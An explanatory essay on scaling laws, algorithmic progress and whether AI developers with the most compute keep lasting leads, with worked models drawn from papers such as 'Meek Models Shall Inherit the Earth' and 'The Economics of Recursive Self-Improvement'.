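# Whether deep learning's returns to scale saturate, and what that means for who holds the best algorithms

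## What it means for returns to scale to saturate

Deep learning is the technique behind current AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude. A developer sets up a large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and tunes them on data until the network does its job well. For more than a decade, these networks have improved as developers used more parameters, more data and, above all, more computing power, or "compute". The improvement from such an increase is the return to scale. Returns saturate when more of an input brings little further gain, so anyone who claims that returns have saturated has to specify the input, such as compute or data, and how the gain is measured.

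Saturation matters for competition because a few companies can afford far more compute than everyone else. If a developer has ten times the compute of its nearest rival, and both keep growing at that ratio, its lead could grow, hold or vanish. Some people expect the lead to last because money on that scale also pays for research, which yields better training methods that rivals either never learn of or lack the compute to benefit from. Others expect rivals to narrow the gap because each further increase in compute improves a model by less. The two sides disagree partly about the facts and partly about which quantity to measure.

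### Compute, loss and the scaling law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single floating-point operation, such as a multiplication. The Transformer newsletter article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (2025) compares 10^27 FLOP to a standard laptop running for 30 million years. It also cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 specialised chips for 90 to 100 days, which is on the order of 10^25 FLOP.

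A language model's training begins with pretraining, in which the network processes a vast body of text and, at every point, assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining loss measures how badly it does this on text it has not seen. It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed, so lower is better. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30. Some researchers instead quote perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 6 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. AI laboratories use loss in their work, and Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, calls it an excellent tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will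 be after pretraining (Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*).

Loss falls with compute along a fairly regular curve, the scaling law:

L(C) = A·C^(−α) + L0

Here C is training compute, and A is a constant that depends on the methods and the data. L0 is the loss floor, which no model can get below because text is partly unpredictable. After "the capital of France is", the next word is close to certain, but after "she opened the door and saw", it could be almost anything. The scaling exponent α determines how fast the loss above the floor shrinks as compute grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls α the return-to-scale exponent.

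*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses A = 1070, α = 0.155 and L0 = 1.7 in the formula. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss above the floor by 10^(−0.155), or about 0.70, so it removes about 30% of the remaining loss above the floor. Halving the loss above the floor takes nearly ninety times the compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss above the floor | Total loss |
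|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.904 |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 1.843 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.800 |
| 10^27 | 0.070 | 1.770 |

If the leader uses 10^26 FLOP and the follower 10^25, the leader's loss is lower by 0.043. If both increase their compute tenfold, the difference falls to 0.030, and another tenfold increase reduces it to 0.021. The absolute difference shrinks toward zero, but the leader's loss above the floor stays at 70% of the follower's. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson base their case that small developers will converge on large ones mainly on the absolute difference, so their argument depends largely on whether that is the right measure.

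The formula has forecast loss well over the ranges where developers have used it. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its compute, as *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) recounts. But the formula is a curve that researchers fit to experiments, with no theorem behind it, and the exponent they get depends on whether they include a floor. The same paper surveys published exponents and finds values near 0.05 almost everywhere that researchers left the floor out; at 0.05, ten times the compute removes only 11% of the loss. For one set of runs, the exponent was 0.067 without a floor and 0.120 with one. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports a difference of nearly a factor of two in the exponent for how loss falls with the number of parameters, based on a family of six small models. A curve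 with a low exponent and no floor describes slow improvement that never ends, while one with a higher exponent and a floor describes faster improvement towards a limit. The two curves can run close together across the range of the experiments and diverge at the larger scales that researchers want to forecast. Nobody knows where the floor is for the text that matters, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes this for his own company's data in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026).

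### Three things that can saturate

Diminishing returns can refer to several relations, including how much loss falls as compute increases. Two others matter as much to a developer's lead: how much useful capability improves as loss falls, and how much algorithms improve with research spending. Any of the three can flatten while the others do not.

Lower loss is valuable because it can make a model more capable, but the link between loss and useful work is loose. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson fitted scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, as an S-shaped function of loss. As loss falls, scores rise slowly, then steeply, then level off. On that plateau, a leader can keep cutting its loss without scoring higher, though this may reflect the limits of the exam more than those of the model. They also consider tasks that need several correct steps in a row, where the chance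 of success is the single-step rate raised to the power of the number of steps. If one model gets 98% of steps right and another 99%, they would score a point apart on an exam, but on a task of a hundred steps the weaker model would succeed about 13% of the time and the stronger about 37%.

Average loss can also hide new abilities. Elementary arithmetic makes up a tiny share of all text, so a model that learns to add barely improves its average loss. Pachocki goes much further and expects measured progress to slow near the floor, while each small gain there corresponds to a larger increase in intelligence. If he is right, a leader's models could keep pulling ahead in ability even where the loss curve is flattest. This is still a conjecture, and nobody knows where that part of the curve is.

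Capability can also rise while pretraining loss stays the same. After pretraining, developers train their models with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training procedure strengthens whatever earned a good score. Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on this stage. Pretraining loss also does not measure the benefit of having a model work through a problem in writing before answering, which Pachocki describes as a drastic increase in capability. A flat loss curve is therefore weak evidence that models have stopped improving.

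Developers also spend money on research, hiring staff and running experiments to find algorithms that make training cheaper. The returns to this spending saturate if each further improvement costs more than the one before. In this field, "algorithm" covers the design of the network, the procedure that adjusts its parameters, the split of compute between a bigger network and more text, and often the recipe for choosing the data. An opinion piece in Gradient Updates, a newsletter from the research organisation Epoch AI, suggests that better data may account for most of what is called algorithmic progress.

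The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest in which volunteers compete to train a fixed small language model as fast as possible, gives some idea of what improvements cost. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* (2026) describes a study of the contest's history by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Since May 2024, 82 improvements had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold speedup. METR estimated that each one-percent gain took roughly 16 hours of human work, or about $2,500, most of it spent on ideas that failed. A 33-fold speedup takes some 350 compounded one-percent gains, so if each cost the same, the whole record would represent nearly $900,000 of labour. METR calls its estimate very uncertain. The estimate is also an average, so it can't be used to tell whether later gains cost more than earlier ones, which is what saturation would mean here.

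The combination of how much loss a developer can still remove and how quickly it finds cheaper ways to remove it matters more than either factor alone. A developer might have plenty of loss left to remove but no new ideas for doing so cheaply. Another might be close to the lowest achievable loss and still find a way, every few months, to reach the same loss for half the money. It could use the savings to lower prices or fund reinforcement learning.

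### Measuring algorithms in units of compute

Researchers compare better algorithms with more chips by expressing the algorithmic improvement in compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the standard definition. The compute-equivalent gain is the training compute an old algorithm needs to reach a given performance, divided by the training compute a new one needs to match it. If the old algorithm needs three times as much, the gain is 3.

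Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the compute-equivalent gain of the algorithms in use. If the leader with ten times its follower's compute also has private methods with a gain of 3, its effective compute is thirty times the follower's. With α = 0.155, its loss above the floor then drops from 70% of the follower's to 59%. A follower whose methods had a gain of 10 over the leader's would match the leader's loss with a tenth of the chips.

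A lead in effective compute can also be expressed as a lead in time. If the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute and both use the same methods, the follower reaches the leader's present level once its own effective compute has grown tenfold. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson use historical growth rates of fivefold a year for training compute and 2.8-fold a year for algorithms. At those rates, effective compute grows fourteenfold a year, and the follower is ten to eleven months behind. This lag stays the same as long as the growth rates do, even as the difference in loss shrinks towards zero. If effective compute only doubled each year, a tenfold gap would be a lag of more than three years.

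All of this treats the compute-equivalent gain as one number that holds for any size of training run. That is true of some algorithms, which give the same gain to a student with one chip as to a company with a hundred thousand. An algorithm is scale-dependent if its gain grows with compute. In the formula, this happens when the new method improves the exponent α as well as the constant A. As a made-up example, suppose a method raises the exponent from 0.10 to 0.12 and leaves the floor unchanged. The compute-equivalent gain then grows in proportion to C^0.2, or about 1.6-fold for every tenfold increase in compute. A method with a gain of 2 at 10^20 FLOP would have a gain of 20 at 10^25 FLOP.

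*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute throughout and acknowledges two limitations of this single number. It doesn't reflect that progress may be greater at large scales than at small ones. It also doesn't distinguish between making an existing capability cheaper and reaching a new one, which affect leaders and followers quite differently.

### Secret methods and methods that need scale

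Secrecy can keep a follower from benefiting from an algorithm because the follower does not know the method. METR's staff spent from August to October 2026 inside Anthropic, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic then redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's report, which survives in German translation as uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, the company said it aimed to remove confidential information that could advance other AI developers. So at least one leading developer believes it has findings that its rivals lack and would benefit from. Outsiders cannot estimate the compute-equivalent gain from those findings, which is a persistent problem with using secrecy to explain any developer's lead.

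A follower can also know a method but lack the compute needed to make it worthwhile. Mixture-of-experts is a published example. The designer divides parts of the network into many sub-networks, the "experts", and only a few of them run for any given token, so the model can have far more parameters without a matching rise in the computation per step. Forethought cites two studies in which the advantage over an ordinary network keeps growing with training compute, so a developer with small training runs benefits less from the method. The Transformer, the network design that underlies nearly all current language models, may be another example. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured a gain over its predecessor that rose from about 8-fold to 29-fold within their experiments.

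*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case with a toy model. In the model, better algorithms raise capability in proportion, but only while training compute exceeds the level of the algorithms. Once the algorithms reach the level of compute, further ideas add nothing until compute increases. A follower in that position would gain no capability from learning all of the leader's algorithmic secrets.

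The distinction matters because the two gaps close in different ways. A secret can get out when one researcher changes jobs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) lists other ways methods reach followers, including blog posts, espionage, talk at San Francisco parties, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. None of these gives a follower the compute for a training run of 10^26 FLOP. When a method helps only at large scale, a follower whose compute keeps growing will reach that scale some time after the leader did. By then the leader may have moved on to methods that help only at even larger scales, or there may be no such methods left to find.

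Algorithms are *concentrated* when one or a few developers get a much larger compute-equivalent gain from the best methods than others do, for either reason. They are *spread* when most serious developers get about the same gain at the compute they have. A published algorithm can still be concentrated. For example, everyone may know about mixture-of-experts while most of its benefit goes to the developers who can afford the largest runs.

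## The argument that scale buys algorithms others cannot reach

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the *Lock Down the Labs* chapter of *Situational Awareness* that a few AI developers would get far ahead of everyone else. Laboratories had published almost everything until a couple of years earlier, he wrote, so a company with enough money could build a fairly good model. The leaders had since stopped publishing, and he expected "far more divergence" between laboratories and between countries. He predicted that a few American laboratories would hold an advantage worth 10 or 100 times as much compute, unless their secrets leaked. He estimated that algorithmic efficiency grew about threefold a year, so a tenfold advantage amounts to about two years of unpublished progress.

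Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a different reason in 2025. He argued that AI systems will help build better AI systems, so "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted in Whitfill and Wu, 2025, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* similarly warns that if AI research accelerates, developers with nearly equal technical skill could end up with very unequal capabilities.

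Neither Aschenbrenner's reason nor Amodei's requires large experiments. The fullest version of the argument adds them, and runs like this:

1. Ideas that help in small training runs often fail in large ones, so a developer has to test them near the scale at which it will use them.
2. Only the richest developers can afford many such tests.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so each further gain costs more.
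4. The results stay secret, or they help only developers with enough compute to use them.
5. The lead that follows pays for the next round of research, and so sustains itself.

### Why small experiments can mislead

Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that research teams have long lists of ideas and that the hard part is choosing among them with poor information. A team tests an idea on models of several sizes, draws a trend through the results and bets that it will continue. Sometimes it doesn't, and a change that helped small models makes a large one worse. Data filtering may be an example. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, claims that removing poor text helps when compute is scarce, but that with enough compute it is best to remove nothing.

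Small runs can also make a good idea look bad. If a method's gain grows with compute, it may do no better in a small run than a carefully tuned older method, and a team that can afford only small runs will drop it.

It is less clear how close to full scale a test has to be. One outside guess is that developers test new methods with at least a hundredth of the compute of the final run. For a final run of 10^27 FLOP, that means tests of at least 10^25 FLOP, roughly what OpenAI used to train GPT-4.

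People who forecast AI progress disagree about whether "frontier scale" is a meaningful requirement. The frontier moves every year, and sceptics ask why the size of today's largest run should matter to research whose benefits come later. Developers still use the Transformer and mixture-of-experts, so the requirement can't be right in its strict form, which implies that nothing discovered so far will help a model trained with a hundred times today's compute. Defenders answer that old gains carry over and accumulate, but that each new one takes a larger experiment to find. This is reasonable, but it weakens the case for a lasting lead, because a follower can use everything that carries over without repeating the experiments.

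Some ideas also come from very small experiments. Muon, an optimizer (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters during training), originated in the NanoGPT speedrun, whose model has only 124 million parameters. According to METR's *Evidence on AI R&D Progress from NanoGPT* (2026), two large Chinese models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, later used it. Someone still had to check that Muon worked in models that large, but discovering it did not require a frontier laboratory.

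### Who can afford the experiments

Experiments use most of a developer's research compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that final training runs used 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while the rest went to experiments and other training that never reached a product. It reports similar ratios for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of open models.

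This supports the claim that finding algorithms takes a lot of compute, but not the claim that only the developers with the most compute can look for them. Suppose the leader's largest run uses 10^27 FLOP and a follower's uses 10^26. A test at 10^25 FLOP takes 1% as much compute as the leader's largest run and 10% as much as the follower's. The follower can run the test, but it can run only a tenth as many for the same share of its compute. A developer with a thousandth of the leader's compute can't run it. So the argument applies much more strongly to universities and small companies than to the leader's nearest rivals.

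### One pool of ideas or many

The value of those extra tests depends on where improvements come from. Forethought contrasts two pictures. In one, researchers draw all improvements from a single pool, and each improvement gives the same compute-equivalent gain at any scale. More compute lets a developer run more experiments, but running bigger experiments does not make good ideas easier to find. A follower that finds an idea two years late still gets the full gain.

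In the other picture, each new level of compute lets developers find methods that help little below that level. The developer with the most compute gets there first and searches alone for a while, until others have enough compute to search too. A method found late can even help more than it would have earlier, because developers then apply it to larger runs.

New pools of algorithms favour whoever has the most compute, but they also help followers by making good algorithms easier to notice. Forethought imagines that nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026. Even a badly built one would then beat its predecessor, the LSTM, by perhaps a hundredfold instead of a thousandfold, and the difference would be easy to see. Forethought concludes that governments would struggle to hold back algorithmic progress while training runs keep growing. A company trying to keep a method secret faces the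 same difficulty, because a rival will probably find the method unaided once it has enough compute for the method to give a large gain. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute reaches the leader's present scale in about 17 months.

This reasoning is persuasive for a method as important as the Transformer. But a method that saves a fifth of the compute is much harder to distinguish from noise at any scale, and a leader may have dozens of those. Nobody knows what the unopened pools contain, either. Forethought points out that if each pool is different, past discoveries are a poor guide to the next one, which might hold far more than the last or almost nothing.

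### How quickly ideas run out

Economists describe the rising cost of discovery with an idea-production function. A common form, from Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, is:

dA/dt = R^λ · A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, or how little compute it takes to reach a given capability. R is research effort, which combines people, experiments and, increasingly, AI systems. The exponent λ measures how well research can be done in parallel. When λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of discovery, and when it is below 1, some of the extra effort is wasted. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, R^λ · A^(−β).

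The key parameter is β, which measures how much harder each discovery makes the next. If β is above zero and research effort stays constant, growth slows as efficiency rises. With λ and β both equal to 1, a developer that has doubled its efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep efficiency growing at the same rate. If β is zero, constant effort gives steady exponential growth. If β is negative, each discovery makes the next easier, and growth speeds up even with constant effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* notes that economists find ideas getting harder to discover in industries from farming to semiconductors, so β is well above zero there. Historical studies of software and AI algorithms also suggest that ideas get harder to discover.

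The ceiling also differs between types of algorithm. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, research can at most double its speed. Other methods have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again.

The NanoGPT speedrun shows, at small scale, how the cost of improvements rises. METR (2026) estimates that each one-percent gain has cost $2,500 in the records set since January 2025. Before that, a one-percent gain cost about $200. The work behind all 82 records comes to about 1,650 hours, or $250,000, far less than if every one-percent gain had cost $2,500.

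Most of the twelvefold rise in work per one-percent gain seems to come from a change in where the ideas originated, which makes it weaker evidence that easy ideas run out than it first appears. Early contributors mainly copied or adapted techniques that others had already developed. Later contributors had to invent more of their own, and METR estimates that an invented change takes about eight times as much work per one-percent gain as a copied one. After January 2025, the work per one-percent gain hardly changed even as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, so β was close to zero over that doubling of speed.

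METR found this surprising and doubts that it would hold over a wider range. The evidence is also thin. Two prolific contributors estimated their hours on six records, and a language model estimated the effort behind the rest from the code and discussions. The model's estimates matched the contributors' figures only weakly. One contributor had also spent around 500 hours thinking and chatting about ideas, which isn't counted towards any record. Contributors said that fewer ideas remained but their tools and intuition had improved, so the two effects roughly cancelled.

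For a follower, the low cost of copying matters more than the flat cost of invention. As long as the leader's methods become known, the follower can keep copying them cheaply while the leader pays for invention.

There are several reasons to be careful about applying any of this to frontier laboratories. A speedrun entry trains in under two minutes, so testing an idea costs very little, and one contributor said that ideas were scarce, not compute. METR notes that a frontier developer may need millions of dollars of training compute to see whether a pretraining method works. Costs at the frontier could therefore climb steeply even if good ideas were no scarcer. The speedrun also fixes the data and the target loss, and its public history omits failed attempts.

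The contest's fixed size is another problem. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Hans Gundlach found no method in the speedrun whose gain clearly grows strongly with scale. The gains were similar in models of 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and slightly larger in the smaller models. Some may be tuning tricks that work at only one size. The speedrun therefore measures how fast people use up the improvements available at one scale. We can't tell from it which improvements become possible with ten thousand times the compute.

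### Whether researchers can stand in for compute

If good researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, a follower can reduce some of its disadvantage by hiring them. Better experimental design, for example, might let a team learn from ten small runs what a rival with more chips learns from one large run. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large test, extra researchers just wait for the chips to run it.

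Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is how much a company changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one can make up for a lack of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits progress. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

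They got opposite answers from two reasonable ways of counting compute. When they counted computing operations, they estimated σ at 2.58, which makes researchers and compute good substitutes. Operations had become much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies had bought far more of them per employee. When they counted experiments near the size of the largest model, they estimated σ at about zero. Models had grown so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper.

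The data can't show which is right. Whitfill and Wu had no record of how much compute each company used for research, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they acknowledge that it could make their estimate for frontier experiments badly wrong. It also fits poorly with Epoch AI's estimate that experiments used most of OpenAI's compute in 2024. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress* page, Whitfill and Anson Ho wrote three months later that the debate rests on shakier data than most people realise, and called for experiments.

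Counting frontier experiments has a consequence that rarely comes up in arguments about leads. Whitfill and Wu define their number as:

E = x · (research compute ÷ training compute)

Here x is the benefit of extrapolating from smaller runs. A team that can predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size has an x of 1,000. Since E depends on a ratio, a leader with ten times as much compute for both research and training gets no more frontier experiments than its follower. Each of its experiments needs ten times as much compute. On this account, the leader's extra compute speeds up discovery only if larger experiments reveal methods that smaller ones can't, which depends on what the new pools contain.

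AI research agents may change the balance, because they turn compute directly into research labour. In METR's tests on the speedrun, the best agents found improvements of only 1% to 1.5% on budgets of up to $10,000, and most of that money went on experiments. Much of the agents' work was adjusting settings. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare such agents to a robot that helps to pick apples but reaches only the lower branches. If that is right, even a rich owner gains little by spending more on the same agent.

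Agents do better in newer results. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two weeks in which agents ran about 10,000 experiments on a version of the contest limited mainly to the optimizer and its settings. They used around 14,000 hours on H200 chips and reached 2,930 training steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990. The speedrun contributors whom METR interviewed had spent only $3,000 to $4,000 each on chips across all their records, so the agents used compute to make progress that people had made with ideas. Human contributors have since cut the record to 2,600 steps. On Prime Intellect's later leaderboard, Anthropic's Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap between the 3,290-step starting point and that human record.

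A developer with more chips can run more such agents, and this is the best current evidence that more compute leads to better algorithms. But the leader is not the only developer with top agents. On the same leaderboard, Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, closed 52% of the gap, while Anthropic's Opus 5 closed 54%.

### Whether the results stay out of reach

Aschenbrenner's own account gives reasons to doubt that laboratories can keep their secrets. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important ones, with almost no background checks. A rival could offer any of them $100 million to move. *Situational Awareness* called for better security, and its forecast that a few laboratories would be far ahead depended on that security being put in place. He thought this was possible. Quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation,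 and he guessed that only dozens of people need to know how a given breakthrough works in detail.

Some of the most important methods of the past decade help mainly at large scale. An appendix to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that researchers may have found these methods because they were preparing for large runs. A company with plenty of compute has little reason to look for methods that help only in small runs. Academic laboratories already look for such methods to some extent, and a company short of compute has strong reason to do the same. A follower might therefore find good algorithms that the leader never looked for.

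Nobody has shown how far that route goes. The speedrun is the closest thing to a test. Gundlach calculates that efficiency at its scale, with the data held fixed, rose about 1.6-fold a year between 2019 and 2026, about half the threefold annual rate that researchers often quote for language models in general.

### When a lead sustains itself

If developers share nothing, the idea-production function can be used to estimate how a lead in research effort becomes a lead in algorithms. Suppose one developer has ten times the research effort of another and both increase it at the same rate. Ideas get harder to find as a developer's algorithms improve, so the leader's progress slows until both improve at the same rate. The ratio of their algorithms' efficiencies then settles and stays at 10^(λ/β). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* takes λ/β to be about 1, because algorithmic efficiency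 and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. The leader's algorithms would therefore eventually be about ten times as efficient.

A rich developer can gain only so much by adding researchers. Phil Trammell argued in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that the difficulty of dividing up and recombining work might hold back even millions of automated researchers. A low λ in the formula represents this difficulty.

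AI assistance makes better algorithms matter more, because they now increase research effort too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* examines when this loop would keep accelerating without more people or chips. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying effective compute by about 2.7 adds roughly 6.5 points. If λ/β is 1, the acceleration continues only if those 6.5 points also multiply research effort by at least 2.7, which is about 15% more effort per point.

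The paper roughly estimates the actual figure at 9% per point, based on a fourfold gain compounded over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was not clearly above zero. By spring 2026, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. Such self-reports are probably too high, which would put the true average below 9%, but the benefit per point also appears to be rising.

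The threshold depends on how fast algorithms improve, so the comparison is less reassuring than it looks. The paper also lists an estimate that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. At that rate, with the same growth in research effort, the threshold falls to about 7%, which the loop would already have passed.

A lead can also widen considerably while returns are below the threshold. At 9% a point, each 1% gain in efficiency raises research effort by a little over 0.5%, and that effort produces further gains. With λ/β at 1 and equal training compute, a tenfold advantage in people and experiments would eventually become an advantage in algorithms of two hundredfold or more. The calculation depends heavily on one survey answer and assumes that the follower never learns from the leader. Above the threshold, the ratio has no limit, at least until something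 else runs short.

Many inputs could run short, including data, experimental compute and training compute. In a note on the paper, Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, its lead author, review these possible bottlenecks, find no overwhelming evidence for any of them, and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. If experiments and researchers are strong complements, automated researchers would soon be limited by compute, and the developer with the most chips would keep its advantage even as its acceleration faded.

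The feedback can also be financial, since a better model earns more revenue or attracts more investment, which pays for more chips and research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, find that growth across an economy becomes explosive when technological and economic feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas. For a single company, the equivalent feedback depends on customers and investors continuing to choose the leader.

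AI progress can become self-sustaining without the leader's advantage doing so. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like the one for an epidemic. Progress amplifies itself once each improvement adds more to future research than the growing difficulty takes away. When the model includes several organisations that share improvements, the field can pass that point even though none of them would do so alone. In that case, the leader's discoveries speed up its rivals' research as well as its own.

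## Mathematical models in which smaller developers catch up

The argument for a lasting lead depends on how much laboratories' experiments cost, how fast ideas run out and who can keep a secret. The best-known argument for convergence, in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* by Gundlach and colleagues, uses hardly any of this. A "meek" model is one that someone trains or runs with little money. The paper takes the scaling law as given and compares a leader that raises its spending every year with a follower whose budget stays fixed. The leader pulls ahead for a few years, and then the follower starts to close the gap.

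### A growing budget against a fixed one

Both developers start with $1,000 for a training run, which buys 10^20 FLOP at the paper's price of 10^17 FLOP per dollar. Better hardware lets a dollar buy 1.4 times as much compute each year, and algorithms again improve 2.8-fold a year. The leader also increases its spending 3.57-fold a year. This is the historical fivefold annual growth in training compute divided by the 1.4-fold hardware improvement.

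The follower's effective compute therefore grows by 1.4 × 2.8 = 3.92 a year, and the leader's by 3.92 × 3.57, or about 14. The next step is to put each developer's compute into the fitted law, L = 1070·C^(−0.155) + 1.7, and subtract the leader's loss from the follower's. The floor of 1.7 appears in both losses and cancels:

gap(t) = 1070·C0^(−0.155) · [3.92^(−0.155t) − 14^(−0.155t)]

C0 is the starting compute and t is the time in years. For 10^20 FLOP, the part before the brackets comes to 0.85, which is the loss above the floor that both developers start with. Inside the brackets, both terms start at 1 and shrink towards zero. The leader's term shrinks faster, so the gap opens. After a while the leader has little loss left to remove, while the follower still has plenty, and the gap closes again. The turning point comes where the derivative is zero:

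t = ln(ln 14 ÷ ln 3.92) ÷ (0.155 · ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years

| Year | Leader's budget | Follower's loss above the floor | Leader's loss above the floor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0 |
| 1 | $3,570 | 0.688 | 0.565 | 0.123 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 0.419 | 0.217 | 0.202 |
| 5 | $580,000 | 0.295 | 0.110 | 0.185 |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.102 | 0.014 | 0.088 |

When the leader's advantage in loss peaks, it has 70 times the follower's compute. By year ten it has 336,000 times as much, but its advantage is less than half what it was. If the leader had stopped raising its budget after year five, at $580,000, the gap in year ten would be 0.064. Raising the budget to $336 million instead adds only 0.024 to the gap. Gundlach and colleagues tried a similar halt in investment and also found that it made little difference.

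The starting budget affects the size of the peak but not its timing. If both developers start from 10^26 FLOP, the gap still peaks after 3.3 years, but at only 0.024, because they have much less loss left to remove. The time to the peak is measured from when the follower's budget was last enough to train a state-of-the-art model, which the paper dates to 2017 for a budget of $1,000. For a budget like GPT-2's, which the paper puts at $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, the peak falls in the early to middle 2020s.

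When the gap peaks depends heavily on the scaling exponent. The value of 0.155 comes from Chinchilla, DeepMind's 2022 scaling study, while Kaplan's earlier study at OpenAI found 0.057. With the lower exponent, the gap would peak after about nine years. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, trace most of the disagreement to differences in how the two studies counted compute, the size of their models and the form of the curve. That favours the higher exponent, but it also shows that a fit to small models can misdate the peak by several years.

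Under the same equation, however, the follower's lag in years grows indefinitely, by almost half a year every year. In year ten, the follower has the effective compute that the leader had after 5.2 years, so it is 4.8 years behind.

### If the leader keeps its algorithms to itself

Both developers' growth includes the factor of 2.8 for algorithms. This assumes that a developer with $1,000 to spend gets every improvement as soon as the leader does, and that each improvement helps both equally. The last section gave several reasons to doubt this.

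To rerun the equation without that assumption, suppose the follower gets better hardware but no new algorithms, so its effective compute grows only 1.4-fold a year while the leader's still grows 14-fold. The figures in this illustration do not come from the paper.

| | Shared algorithms | Private algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| Year in which the gap peaks | 3.3 | 5.8 |
| Gap at the peak | 0.20 | 0.55 |
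| Gap in year ten | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Follower's lag in year ten | 4.8 years | 8.7 years |

The gap still closes eventually, because hardware keeps improving for everyone. But well past the peak it halves only every 13 years, compared with every 3.3 years when algorithms are shared. It would not shrink to 0.09 until about year 43, whereas in the original version it reaches that level in year 10.

Total secrecy for a decade is an extreme case, and a delay weakens the result much less. If every improvement reaches the follower two years late, the gap peaks at 0.39 in year two and falls to 0.13 by year ten. The result therefore holds fairly well if the leader's methods leak late, but if a large share of them never leaks, it fails over any period that a company or a government would plan for.

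Customers can also benefit from a leader's secret without learning it, by using the leader's product. Gundlach and colleagues model a customer with a fixed budget of one cent per million tokens for running a model. They assume that the price of running a model of a given ability falls ninefold a year, the slowest of the published estimates they considered. The customer can then afford a model nine times as large each year. Training compute rises with the square of size in a well-proportioned model, so the effective compute behind the customer's model grows 81-fold a year, or roughly 227-fold with better training algorithms. The leader's effective compute grows only 14-fold a year, so within a few years the customer can afford to run the best model. They acknowledge that this calculation counts some algorithmic progress twice. It also requires the leader to sell access to its best model or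 release it, and it doesn't help a rival developer that wants to build its own.

### From a gap in loss to a gap in ability

Gundlach and colleagues first use their S-shaped fit to MMLU scores to convert the gap in loss between leader and follower into a gap in ability. The two scores start out similar, separate, and then converge again near the top of the curve.

The fit is weaker than it looks. Measured losses were unavailable for most of the models, so the paper calculates each loss from the model's number of parameters and amount of training data, using the Chinchilla law. No model in the data scored above 80%, so the curve levels off there, which is partly why the scores converge.

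The same ceiling distorts their results for tasks with several steps. Even a model at the ceiling completes a chain of five exam questions only 33% of the time, so the largest possible gap between leader and follower shrinks as the chain gets longer. They point out that this effect would matter less for tasks that models can do with high accuracy. A more robust finding is that the leader stays ahead for longer when a task has more steps.

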